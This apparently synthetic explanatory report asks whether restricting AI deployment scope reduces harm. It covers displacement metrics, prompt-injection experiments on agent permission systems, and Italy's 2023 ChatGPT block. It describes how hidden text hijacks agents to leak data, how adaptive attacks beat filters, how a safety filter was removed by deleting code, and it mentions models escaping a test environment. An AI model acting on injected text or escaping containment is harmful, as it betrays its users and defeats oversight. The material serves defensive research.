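# Does restricting who can use an AI system, and for what, reduce harm?

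## What narrowing deployment means and how its effect is measured

Deployment scope means who may use an AI system, with which tools and data, and in which settings. Developers choose it when they deploy a system, and governments sometimes overrule them. Both have narrowed it to try to prevent misuse and accidents. For example, a company may keep a model that is good at finding software flaws away from the public, a regulator may bar minors from a chatbot, or a city may confine driverless taxis to certain streets. Such limits clearly change what happens on the restricted system. It is harder to tell whether they reduce total harm, because people who lose access can find other ways to do the same thing. Much of the debate over access to AI is about how many of them do.

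### Users, tools, data and setting

A homework helper open only to school-registered accounts limits who can use it. An email assistant that can draft replies but not send them has limited tools. An employer that lets the office chatbot search the staff handbook but not the personnel files limits its data. A driverless taxi that runs only inside one mapped district has a limited setting. For software, the usual limited setting is a sandbox, which *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes as an isolated environment with little or no access to storage, memory and the network.

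Developers often most want to limit the purpose an AI system is used for, but they can't do this directly, so they have to approximate it. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, an early academic case for controlling access to AI models, imagines a developer who does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis. The developer could remove medical text from the training data, vet users and turn away anyone who plans to diagnose, or filter requests and answers. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call such filters usage restrictions, as opposed to user restrictions, which shut out particular people such as known scammers. They found the filters of the time crude. Those on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, for example, blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

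### Misuse and accident

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes, which excludes accidents and incompetence. The distinction matters because a restriction may affect intentional harm quite differently from unintentional harm.

A fraudster banned from one AI service still wants the money. He can open an account under another name, switch to a competitor, download a model, or write the scam emails himself as he did before. Accidents are unintended, so nobody works around a limit in order to cause one. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by operating software) without permission to delete files cannot delete the wrong ones. One would therefore expect limits on tools, data and settings to retain more of their benefit against accidents than limits on users retain against misuse.

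If a restricted agent cannot do a job, however, its user still has to finish it and may hand it to a less restricted agent. The risk of an accident then moves with the job. Some harms are also both accidents and misuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page or email so that an agent reading it will act against its own user. This is an accident for the user but misuse by the attacker, who can try again with different wording.

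### Gated access and open weights

Gated access means that people can use a model only through a service whose owner can screen them, monitor them and cut them off. Shevlane's argument for it starts from the fact that a model's file of trained parameters is both information, which people can copy and inspect, and a tool, which they can run on the right computer. A developer who publishes the file gives away both. The developer cannot take the file back if the model turns out to be dangerous, or stop the first recipients from passing it on.

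Shevlane argues that publishing only part of the information about a model cannot allow useful applications while preventing harmful ones. For example, Microsoft worried that its chatbot DialoGPT would produce offensive output, so it released the model without the last piece of code needed to generate text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. A developer can avoid this all-or-nothing choice by keeping the model on its own servers and giving users access to it there. It can then set rules for requests, block people who break them and withdraw a capability later. These controls work only while users cannot change or rebuild the model themselves, so Shevlane pairs limits on use with limits on modification and reproduction.

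An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so nobody can withdraw access. Users can also remove its safeguards. Anderljung and Hazell note that removing a few lines of code disabled the safety filter in early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

Not everyone can use a model whose weights are open. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, separate release (whether a model is available at all) from access (whether a given person has the hardware, skill and money to use it). They estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines took at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Smaller models derived from the Chinese system DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. Hosting companies widen access by renting out the big open models to people without the hardware,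 and easy interfaces do the same for people without technical skill, including malicious users. How well an open model can substitute for a gated one therefore varies a lot from user to user. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, had earlier divided release into six levels instead of just open and closed, from fully closed through staged, hosted, cloud-based and downloadable access to fully open.

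The main objections to gating are that it concentrates power and forfeits benefits. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warned that careless release can permanently spread a dangerous model around the world, while overly tight control can stifle safety research and concentrate decisions in a few companies. Shevlane's answer to that concentration is to let outside bodies or regulators make the access decisions. Kembery and colleagues also complained that both sides were arguing largely from theory, because there was hardly any data on the effects of different kinds of access.

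A trusted-access programme gives vetted users models or capabilities that the public does not get. The reason for doing this is clearest in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that the same request to find vulnerabilities in some code may come from the person who maintains it or from someone planning to break in. A filter strict enough to stop the attacker also stops the maintainer. Checking who is asking can avoid this problem if the check is reliable.

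### From GPT-2 to the vetted programmes of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but declined to publish it. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned people would use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. It instead released a smaller version with 117 million parameters. In May it published a version with 345 million and shared the two larger ones with selected partners in AI and security. By November the full model was public. OpenAI called this staged release, and intended it to give people time to study each size before the next one came out.

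OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion, a more modest aim than preventing misuse. Staged release also did not let the company recall a version once it was out.

When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the parameters on its own servers and let approved users reach the model through a web page and a programming interface. Shevlane calls this general approach structured access and treats GPT-3 as an early example. He adds that OpenAI had commercial motives as well as a fear of mass-produced disinformation.

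Vetting returned on a larger scale in 2026, this time because of concerns about hacking. OpenAI began its trusted-access pilot in February, and Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Mythos model to find and repair software flaws. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for all customers.

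Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, and OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). OpenAI said it did not want this kind of approval process to become the long-term default. The Commerce Department had lifted its controls on Anthropic's models by 1 July, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026). It was unclear how a company got onto the government's list of trusted partners, according to The Information's report *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

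### Where the harm goes

Most terms for what happens after a restriction come from criminology. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* describes displacement as the relocation of crime from one place, time, target, offence or tactic to another because of an attempt to prevent it. In AI, the equivalent is harm that moves to another service, place, method or time because of a restriction. Circumvention, by contrast, is continued use of the restricted service by people the restriction was meant to exclude, such as a fourteen-year-old who enters a false birth date. Diffusion of benefits is the opposite of displacement, a fall in harm beyond what the restriction covers. It might occur if would-be offenders hear about a crackdown on one service and assume that others are being monitored too.

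The net effect of a restriction is the fall in harm where it applies minus the harm that reappears elsewhere. Suppose people commit 1,000 harmful acts a month with the help of one AI service. A restriction removes 600 of them, but 360 reappear on other services. Displacement is 60% (360 of 600), and the net fall is 240 acts. The service's owner could truthfully report a 60% drop (600 of 1,000), although the drop across all services is 24% (240 of 1,000).

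Counting acts assumes that each does the same harm. If an act does 1.5 times as much harm after it moves, perhaps because the new service has no staff to take down the results, the 360 displaced acts weigh as much as 540 of the old ones and the net fall is worth only 60. In symbols:

net effect = R − m × D

where R is the number of acts removed, D the number displaced and m the harm of a displaced act relative to an original one. In this example the restriction breaks even when m is about 1.67. At m = 2 it leaves things worse by the equivalent of 120 acts, which criminologists would call malign displacement. At m = 0.5, say because fraudsters fall back on clumsier methods, the gain is 420. Any diffusion of benefits goes on top. Circumvention needs no term of its own, because people who got back in are already among the 400 acts still taking place on the restricted service.

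Displacement need not be large. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* summarises a review of 102 evaluations of crime prevention, which checked for displacement or diffusion 572 times. They found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. According to the Center, displacement depends on how motivated the offender is, how well he knows the alternatives, and whether suitable ones are close by. When the local supermarket hires a guard, a casual shoplifter does not cross town to steal elsewhere. It is unclear how reassuring this is for AI, where the next service is often a browser tab away and works in much the same way. A determined group with money has both high motivation and ample opportunity to switch, though even a small obstacle may be enough to stop a bored teenager.

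### Use, harm and the missing comparison

The easiest thing to measure after a restriction is use: accounts closed, requests blocked, visits lost. But use can fall without harm falling, since casual and law-abiding users have the least reason to persist and are likely to give up first. Anderljung and Hazell describe a "Misuse-Use Tradeoff", in which a limit can cut legitimate use by more than it cuts misuse. They would restrict capabilities only where other measures fall short, the potential harm is high and a targeted way to intervene exists. Anthropic's June shutdown ended all use of two models overnight. Anthropic said the bypass that prompted it had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, its customers lost a great deal and the shutdown did little to stop anyone finding those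 flaws. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a model makes possible beyond what people could already do without it.

Comparing harm before and after a restriction can mislead even when the counts are accurate, because authorities tend to act when a problem is at its worst, and such problems often ease by themselves. If 200 of the 600 acts that stopped would have stopped that month anyway, the restriction prevented only 400. Subtracting the 360 displaced acts leaves a net reduction of 40 rather than 240. Estimating what would have happened anyway requires a comparison group that the restriction did not affect.

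A controlled experiment creates a comparison group by assigning the restriction at random, so that any other differences between the two groups are due to chance. Researchers can do this with an agent's tools in a laboratory, but rarely with a law. Most of the evidence on real restrictions therefore has to come from natural experiments, which are studies of events that restricted some people and not others.

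Difference-in-differences estimates a restriction's effect by subtracting the change in an unrestricted group from the change in the restricted group over the same period. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025) recounts how the economists Card and Krueger compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and neighbouring Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 in April 1992. The method assumes that, without the restriction, both groups would have followed parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) advises researchers to plot the estimates over time and test how well their conclusions hold if this assumption fails.

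Researchers use synthetic control when no single unaffected case is similar enough to the restricted one to serve as a comparison. They take a weighted average of several unaffected cases (half from one country, for example, and the rest from two others), choosing the weights so that the average closely matches the restricted case in the years before the restriction. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

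Displacement can make the estimate from either method badly wrong. Suppose a researcher compares the restricted service in the invented example with the rival that received the 360 displaced acts. Harmful acts fall by 600 on the first service and rise by 360 on the second. The difference-in-differences estimate is then a reduction of 960, when the true figure is 240, because the method adds the displaced acts to the reduction instead of subtracting them.

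Police researchers account for displacement by measuring crime in three areas: the target area, a buffer zone where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area unaffected by either. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* covers the usual summary figure, the weighted displacement quotient. It divides the change in the buffer zone by the change in the target area, with both measured relative to the control area. If crime in the control area is steady, the invented example scores −0.6. A negative score indicates displacement, and a score between 0 and −1 means that less crime moved than the intervention prevented.

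An AI service's buffer consists of every rival service, open-weight model and method that needs no AI, rather than the surrounding streets. Some of these alternatives keep no records that a researcher could consult. Solaiman and colleagues observe that models running on private hardware are hard or impossible to monitor. The Center gives the same warning about offenders who move to jurisdictions without data, or to offences that victims seldom report. Studies will therefore usually underestimate displacement and overestimate a restriction's net benefit, by an amount that researchers cannot determine from the data.

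## Experiments that limit an AI agent's tools and data

Researchers can test a limit on an AI agent by giving it the same task twice, once with all its tools and once with fewer, and comparing what goes wrong. Most of these experiments concern prompt injection. They provide the clearest evidence that narrowing deployment scope prevents harm on the restricted system. They also measure how much a restriction reduces the agent's useful work, which affects whether people will accept it.

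### Why text can hijack an agent

An agent works in a loop. Software sends the model the user's request, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model names a tool, and the software runs it and adds the result to the conversation. An email that the agent opens therefore becomes part of the same text as the user's request.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text. Natural language, however, has no grammar that separates commands from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

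Safety training lowers the risk without removing it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites an exercise with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models sometimes complied with injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attackers are more likely to succeed if they can keep trying. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic figures showing that attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

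The damage a hijacked agent can do depends on its abilities. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted text, reaching private data, and changing something or sending something out. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, fetch the data the attacker wants and send it to them. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) applies the rule to teams of agents.

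### An email assistant with one ability removed

Suppose an assistant reads incoming mail and can search the user's whole mailbox and send messages. A stranger emails it a hidden instruction to forward last year's tax return. If the model complies, no other safeguard stops it from sending the return.

If the user removes the assistant's ability to send messages and every other way of sending data out, such as posting to a website, the assistant cannot leak the tax return, even if the model tries to. The user then has to check and send each drafted reply by hand. A stranger could still get a false statement into a summary, because that doesn't require sending anything.

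Alternatively, the assistant could keep its ability to send but open only the message it is answering. It could then decline an invitation but not answer "what price did we agree in March?", which requires searching older mail. It could not read the tax return, but a stranger could still make it send an embarrassing message in the user's name.

The remaining option is to cut off untrusted text, for example by showing the assistant only mail from a few colleagues with secure accounts. Strangers then cannot instruct it, and it can keep its search and sending tools. But it can no longer deal with customers, which may be what the user wanted it for.

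These limits can change from task to task. An assistant doesn't need a sending tool to summarise newsletters, or access to the newsletters to send invitations. Giving a program only the authority its job needs is a principle from the 1970s that computer scientists call least privilege. Alhindi points out that it is hard to apply to agents. The tools an agent needs depend on what the user asks for, so developers usually grant more than any single task requires.

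### Instructions and enforced permissions

A developer can limit a model through an instruction in its prompt or through the software around it. Suppose an email assistant should write only to colleagues, and the developer puts this rule in the prompt. When the assistant reads a stranger's email, the software adds the text to the same prompt, so both the rule and the email influence the model's next tool call. The software then runs that call without checking it against the rule.

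A developer can enforce a permission by keeping a list of allowed tools and recipients outside the model, where hidden text can't alter it. The model still reads the email, and the hidden text may still lead it to produce a call that would send the tax return to the stranger. A separate program checks the tool and the recipient against the list, finds no match and returns an error instead of running the call.

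*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares a prompt telling an agent not to leak data with two enforced policies. The attack succeeded in all five trials with the prompt and in none of the five trials with each policy. These samples are tiny, and a policy that let a third of attacks through would still stop all five about one time in eight. But the result is unsurprising given how enforcement works.

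Enforcement has two weaknesses. The code that enforces a limit can have flaws, as in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment through its only channel to the outside. A permission also usually covers a type of action and does not ensure that a particular action is right, so an agent allowed to pay bills can pay the wrong person.

### AgentDojo and its tool filter

Most of this research uses *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test with four simulated settings: an office account, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. The team combined 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Software then checks the simulated accounts to see whether the agent did the user's task and whether it did the attacker's. The team avoided using an AI model as the judge because an injection might fool the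 judge too.

One defence in the study was a tool filter. Before seeing any untrusted data, the model chose the tools it expected to need, and the software removed the rest. An agent summarising emails would keep the tool for reading them and lose the one for sending them. With the filter, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 7.5% of the time. In a separate part of the study, a similar attack on the same model without the filter succeeded 47.7% of the time.

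The filter worked well because many of the tasks required only reading, while the attacks required writing. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack. The filter also failed when the tools could not be chosen in advance, for instance because the next step depended on the contents of the first document the agent opened. Both problems have persisted in later designs.

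### CaMeL and Progent

Two designs from 2025 replaced the one-time choice of tools with more detailed rules. In one of them, CaMeL, a model writes a program that plans the whole task from the user's request alone, so text injected later cannot add a step. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, so a rule can block a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email.

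Narisetty and colleagues report that, on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. They report no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL was meant to stop. CaMeL processed almost three times as much text as the unprotected agent.

Other teams that reran CaMeL also found that almost no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while two competing designs each completed 59. Part of the gap may come from missing descriptions of what each tool returns. CaMeL's planner needs exact descriptions because it writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that adding them was necessary for reasonable performance, both in its own tests and in the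 original ones. A company could write these descriptions once for each tool.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop and checks every tool call against a list of rules. In its example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the rules allow the agent only to search for that email. The to-do list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary on Slack, so a second model proposes adding those tools. A mathematical solver determines whether each proposed change widens the agent's permissions. The software applies narrower rules automatically, but wider ones need approval. If one of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the agent can't do so without another approval, because it has no permission to send email.

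On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about the same share of useful tasks in both cases. The tests simulated a careless user by approving every request for wider permissions. This made the tests tougher, but it also meant that the low attack rates depended partly on the rule-writing model not being fooled. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion of permissions, no attack succeeded.

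### The same agent with and without permissions

Alhindi ran the cleanest comparison, using seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose core security properties researchers have proved mathematically. He placed two versions of a GPT-4o-mini agent inside the system. One could call every function, and the other could call only those used in AgentDojo's reference solution to the task. Both saw the same prompt and the same full list of functions, so only their permissions differed. He tested them on 249 attack cases and 37 ordinary tasks from the banking and Slack settings, and ran everything three times.

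Attacks succeeded in 48% of runs with all functions available and in 7% with the limited set. The rates barely changed between repetitions (46–49% and 6–7%), so luck cannot explain the difference. Without an attack, the agent completed 68% of tasks with all functions and 58% with the limited set. Alhindi describes this drop as statistically insignificant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real drop, and one of ten percentage points would be substantial.

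Every attack that succeeded despite the limits used only functions the user's task also needed. About half used the payment function, which the agent had so that it could pay a bill. Alhindi then replaced the model with a script that made every call the attacker wanted, to simulate an agent the attacker fully controlled. The script succeeded in 248 of 249 cases with all functions and in 67 with the limited set, so the limits stopped 73% of attacks without relying on the model's judgement.

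The permissions in this experiment were close to ideal because Alhindi took them from the answer key. A developer who sets permissions before knowing the task would grant more. In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) used a more realistic method. They wrote one set of rules for each setting, based on descriptions of its tools and tasks, and fixed the rules before testing. The rules also checked that sensitive details, such as a payment's recipient, came from a trusted source, which addresses the weakness that let attackers use the payment function in Alhindi's test.

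On the full AgentDojo benchmark, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with the newer GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, by 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points respectively. Each condition was run only once, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

### Limits on what an agent can read

Researchers have tested tool limits far more than data limits, although data limits can stop an attack earlier. Alhindi describes an attack in which an agent read a public comment on the software-hosting site GitHub and followed its instruction to copy private code into a public place. The agent could do this because its login gave it access to all of the owner's projects. If the login had covered only the public project, the agent would have had no private code to copy.

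A common way to set such limits is to label information. *SPA* (2026) describes labels for how sensitive information is, which keep secrets from people who should not have them, and labels for how trustworthy it is, which keep dubious text from triggering important actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tested two policies. One restricted which files the agent could read, and the other let it read every file but blocked outgoing email once its context contained both untrusted text and sensitive data. Both stopped all five attacks, but the second leaves the agent more useful until it has to send email.

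Alhindi also tested a limit on untrusted text in a simulated accounts department with five agents. Only one of them read suppliers' emails, and each agent on its own satisfied the Rule of Two. But the agents passed text to one another, so a supplier's words could reach four agents that also saw private data and could act. He sent the team a malicious email asking it to change a supplier's bank details. In 40 runs, the request reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times.

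He then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discarded everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the request reached any agent and no account changed. The experiment used one email and one invented company, so the 7 in 40 result is weak evidence about other teams. The fix works because paying an invoice requires only a few fields. It would not work for an agent that summarises complaints, which needs to read their full text.

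### Attackers who adapt and tasks that change

AgentDojo's standard attacks are older than most of the defences tested on it. Real attackers can see what fails and try something else. Narisetty and colleagues note that twelve earlier defences, which tried to make the model resist or detect injections, mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Another team then tailored attacks to these defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Narisetty and colleagues tested whether Progent was also vulnerable to tailored attacks, using a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B. Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it did no better, at 2.6%. They call this a single small data point and did not try the strongest automated attacks.

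In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test of ten defences on five models, using an automated attacker that learned from its successes. On GPT-4o-mini, a filter that screened incoming text for injections stopped every standard attack but let through 28.0% of adapted ones. Progent let through 8.2% of standard attacks and 7.7% of adapted ones, and CaMeL let through none of either. These results suggest that enforced limits hold up much better than filters against attackers who adapt.

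Vague requests still leave agents more open to attack, because a request like "Do everything on this to-do list" gives outside text more control over the agent than "change my address to 1234 Maple Street". With no defence, standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for the vaguest requests and 43.3% for the fully specified ones. Enforced limits mostly closed this gap, with exceptions. When Progent protected the model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, adapting the attack raised its success rate on the vaguest requests from 4.2% to 20.8%, though this covers only 24 cases.

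AgentDojo's ordinary tasks may be a bigger problem than its attacks. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces 60 tasks that all require this, with about seven steps each and a larger choice of tools. The new tasks also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying, so an agent that ignores everything it reads online cannot finish them.

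Several enforced limits did badly here. The tool filter removed tools that the agent later needed, and Progent's rules became less accurate over long tasks until they blocked almost everything useful. CaMeL, which fixes its plan at the start, completed no tasks. Its attack rate was also zero, but an agent that takes no actions would have the same rate.

The trade-off varies with the design, however. Ma and colleagues ran the same tasks with ROPE, a newer design that accepts a sensitive detail only if it can trace that detail to the user. On GPT-4o-mini, ROPE stopped most attacks and kept nearly all of the agent's usefulness. Usefulness fell more on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where completed tasks dropped from 36.7% to 25.0%. Some of the same researchers developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a design in which one agent reads untrusted material and passes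 short hints to a second agent, which acts. Changing how much the first agent may pass on shifts the balance between safety and usefulness.

| Test and model | Limit | Successful attacks, without and with the limit | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi, GPT-4o-mini | Only the functions each task needs | 48% → 7% | 68% → 58% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, adapting attacker | Progent | 52.4% → 7.7% | 66.7% → 63.2% |
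| Same test | CaMeL | 52.4% → 0% | 66.7% → 26.3% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o, changing tasks | Tool filter | 37.8% → 4.2% | 53.3% → 8.3% |
| Same test | Progent | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 6.7% |
| Same test | CaMeL | 37.8% → 0% | 53.3% → 0% |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, changing tasks, adapting attacker | ROPE | 59.1% → 2.9% | 46.7% → 43.3% |

### From the laboratory to ordinary use

These experiments test the same agent on the same email with and without the limit, so differences between users or time periods cannot distort the result. When researchers repeat the runs, they can also separate the limit's effect from random variation in the model's answers.

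The size of the effect is harder to generalize to other systems. In Ma and colleagues' test, the standard attack worked on Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time without any defence, so a limit had almost no successful attacks to prevent. That low rate may reflect familiarity with the test. Li and colleagues concentrated on older models because newer ones were probably trained on the standard attack's wording. Scoring can also mislead. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) counted only one attack against a new design as successful, and in that case the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that mentioned the one the attacker preferred.

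These rates also describe only cases in which an attack is present. Suppose one task in a thousand involves an injection, and a limit has the effects Alhindi measured. Over 10,000 tasks, the limit would prevent about four of the ten attacks from succeeding and, if the ten-point loss is real, leave about 1,000 more tasks unfinished. That may be worthwhile for an agent that moves a company's money but not for one that sorts newsletters.

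None of these experiments followed ordinary users over weeks of work, so they cannot show how many would approve every request or turn the limits off. Progent's designers found that only 6% of rule changes needed approval, which should help, since people tire of constant prompts. Li and colleagues had to tell their agents to stop asking for confirmation because the agents kept halting to wait for it, and a busy user might well give the same instruction.

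Users could also cancel part of the gain by moving their tasks to an unrestricted agent. In Li and colleagues' test of GPT-4o under attack, Progent prevented about 36 successful attacks per 100 cases, but the agent also completed about 50 fewer of the users' tasks per 100. If users gave those 50 tasks to an unrestricted agent that met the same attacks, and 38% of the attacks succeeded, as they did without Progent, about 19 attacks would succeed. The net reduction would then be 17 per 100 instead of 36.

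## Bans on an AI service or use in one place

Someone has to remove a service already in use before researchers can see whether its users take their work elsewhere. Italy's data protection authority did this in spring 2023, when it blocked ChatGPT for four weeks while people in neighbouring countries kept using it. Economists have since studied how Italian programmers, financial analysts and internet users responded.

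### Four weeks without ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 ChatGPT had a data breach involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment details, according to AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023). Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data. Garante Privacy's later decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), lists among its concerns that ChatGPT gave out false information about people and that it had no age check, so children could receive unsuitable answers even though OpenAI meant it for users over 13. OpenAI could not run the chatbot for Italians without processing their data, and from 31 March people in Italy could no longer access it.

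On 12 April, the regulator, Garante Privacy, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a list of conditions, set out in its statement *ChatGPT*. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, let them object to its use in training, and correct or erase false statements about them. It also had to ask users their age and have a stronger age check working by 30 September. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reported that the service returned on 28 April.

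The block was therefore also a bargaining tool. Its lasting effect on privacy depends on the changes OpenAI made, which stayed in place after the block ended. Some of these were weak at first; a child could pass the initial age gate by typing in a false age. *Theorizing the regulation of generative AI* argues that the whole effort was flawed because the regulator did not understand what was distinctive about the technology. Researchers have studied how the block affected work and how people evaded it, but nobody seems to have measured whether Italians' data was safer afterwards.

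For those purposes the block is a good natural experiment. It came without warning, for reasons unrelated to anyone's output, and affected only Italy while similar countries nearby kept access. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Code* that a block also takes the tool from everyone at once. Comparing people who choose to take up a new tool with those who don't is harder, because the adopters may be more skilled or motivated. But since only Italy lost access, anything else that changed only there that April could be mistaken for an effect of the block.

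### Did programmers produce less?

The first study appeared within three weeks. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed 8,193 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of these, 1,786 were in Italy and the rest in Austria and France. They measured output mainly by whether a user published a release, a packaged version of a program that others can install.

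Their main result was that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. That fall was from a low base, since about 2.4% of users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release on a given day. The block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points relative to the comparison countries. Over the next three working days there was no significant difference.

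Releases were the only measure that changed significantly. Total activity on the site and two broader counts of coding work did not, and users without a listed organisation showed no significant effect on any measure. Only one of the eight results for those two days was therefore significant. If the eight were independent, chance alone would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. Kreitmeir and Raschky also checked activities that ChatGPT can't help with, such as editing a project's wiki, and found no change. This is what one would expect if the block caused the fall in releases, but most of the activities that ChatGPT can help with did not change either.

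A year later the same two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached quite different conclusions. It used data on more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison countries. The economists now counted a day as productive if the user did any of several things, such as uploading code or closing a reported problem. Users did so on about 23% of days, which makes this measure a much better gauge of ordinary work than releases. They also split users by experience instead of by employer.

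Experienced developers showed no systematic change in overall output, although they closed fewer reported problems. Less experienced developers did more without ChatGPT. In the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce something, and the projects they worked on accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect then shrank. An appendix to the new paper confirms the fall in releases, but the paper's argument no longer relies on it.

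Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 slowed beginners down with faulty code. They cite a test in which 52% of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. They concede ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. They also measure experience crudely, by the age of the GitHub account, so a veteran who opened one in 2018 counts as less experienced.

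Bonabi and colleagues studied the same event over a longer period, using data on 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, counting new projects, uploaded code and proposed changes. Developers also learned 8.4% fewer new programming languages. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more.

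| Study | Developers | Countries compared with Italy | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 8,193 | Austria, France | Two weeks around the start | Releases down about 50% for two working days, other measures unchanged |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | 36,374 | Austria, France, Spain | Four working days before and after the start | Less experienced users produced more, experienced users about the same |
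| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | Four months | Productivity down 6.4% |

The two teams contradict each other about beginners. One found that beginners gained from the block, while the other found that ChatGPT helped their productivity more than any other group's. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the periods studied. Software takes weeks to design, test and correct, so a four-day study may record a burst of activity and miss the slowdown that follows. That seems plausible, especially as the beginners' gain was already fading in the second study. But a longer period leaves more room for unrelated events in Italy to affect the result.

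We also can't infer much from the 6.4% fall about how many people stopped using ChatGPT. Output could have fallen this much because every developer lost 6.4%, or because one in four lost about 26% and the rest kept using ChatGPT through a workaround or had never used it.

### Getting around the block

The easiest workaround was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Another was Tor, free software that hides a user's location by routing traffic through several other computers. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control with data from other EU countries to estimate what would have happened to both in Italy without the block.

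On a scale of 0 to 100, Italian search interest in VPNs was 52 points above the estimate on the first working day and averaged 21 points above it over the week. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed, but use of Tor's "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder for websites to recognise, rose by about 9%.

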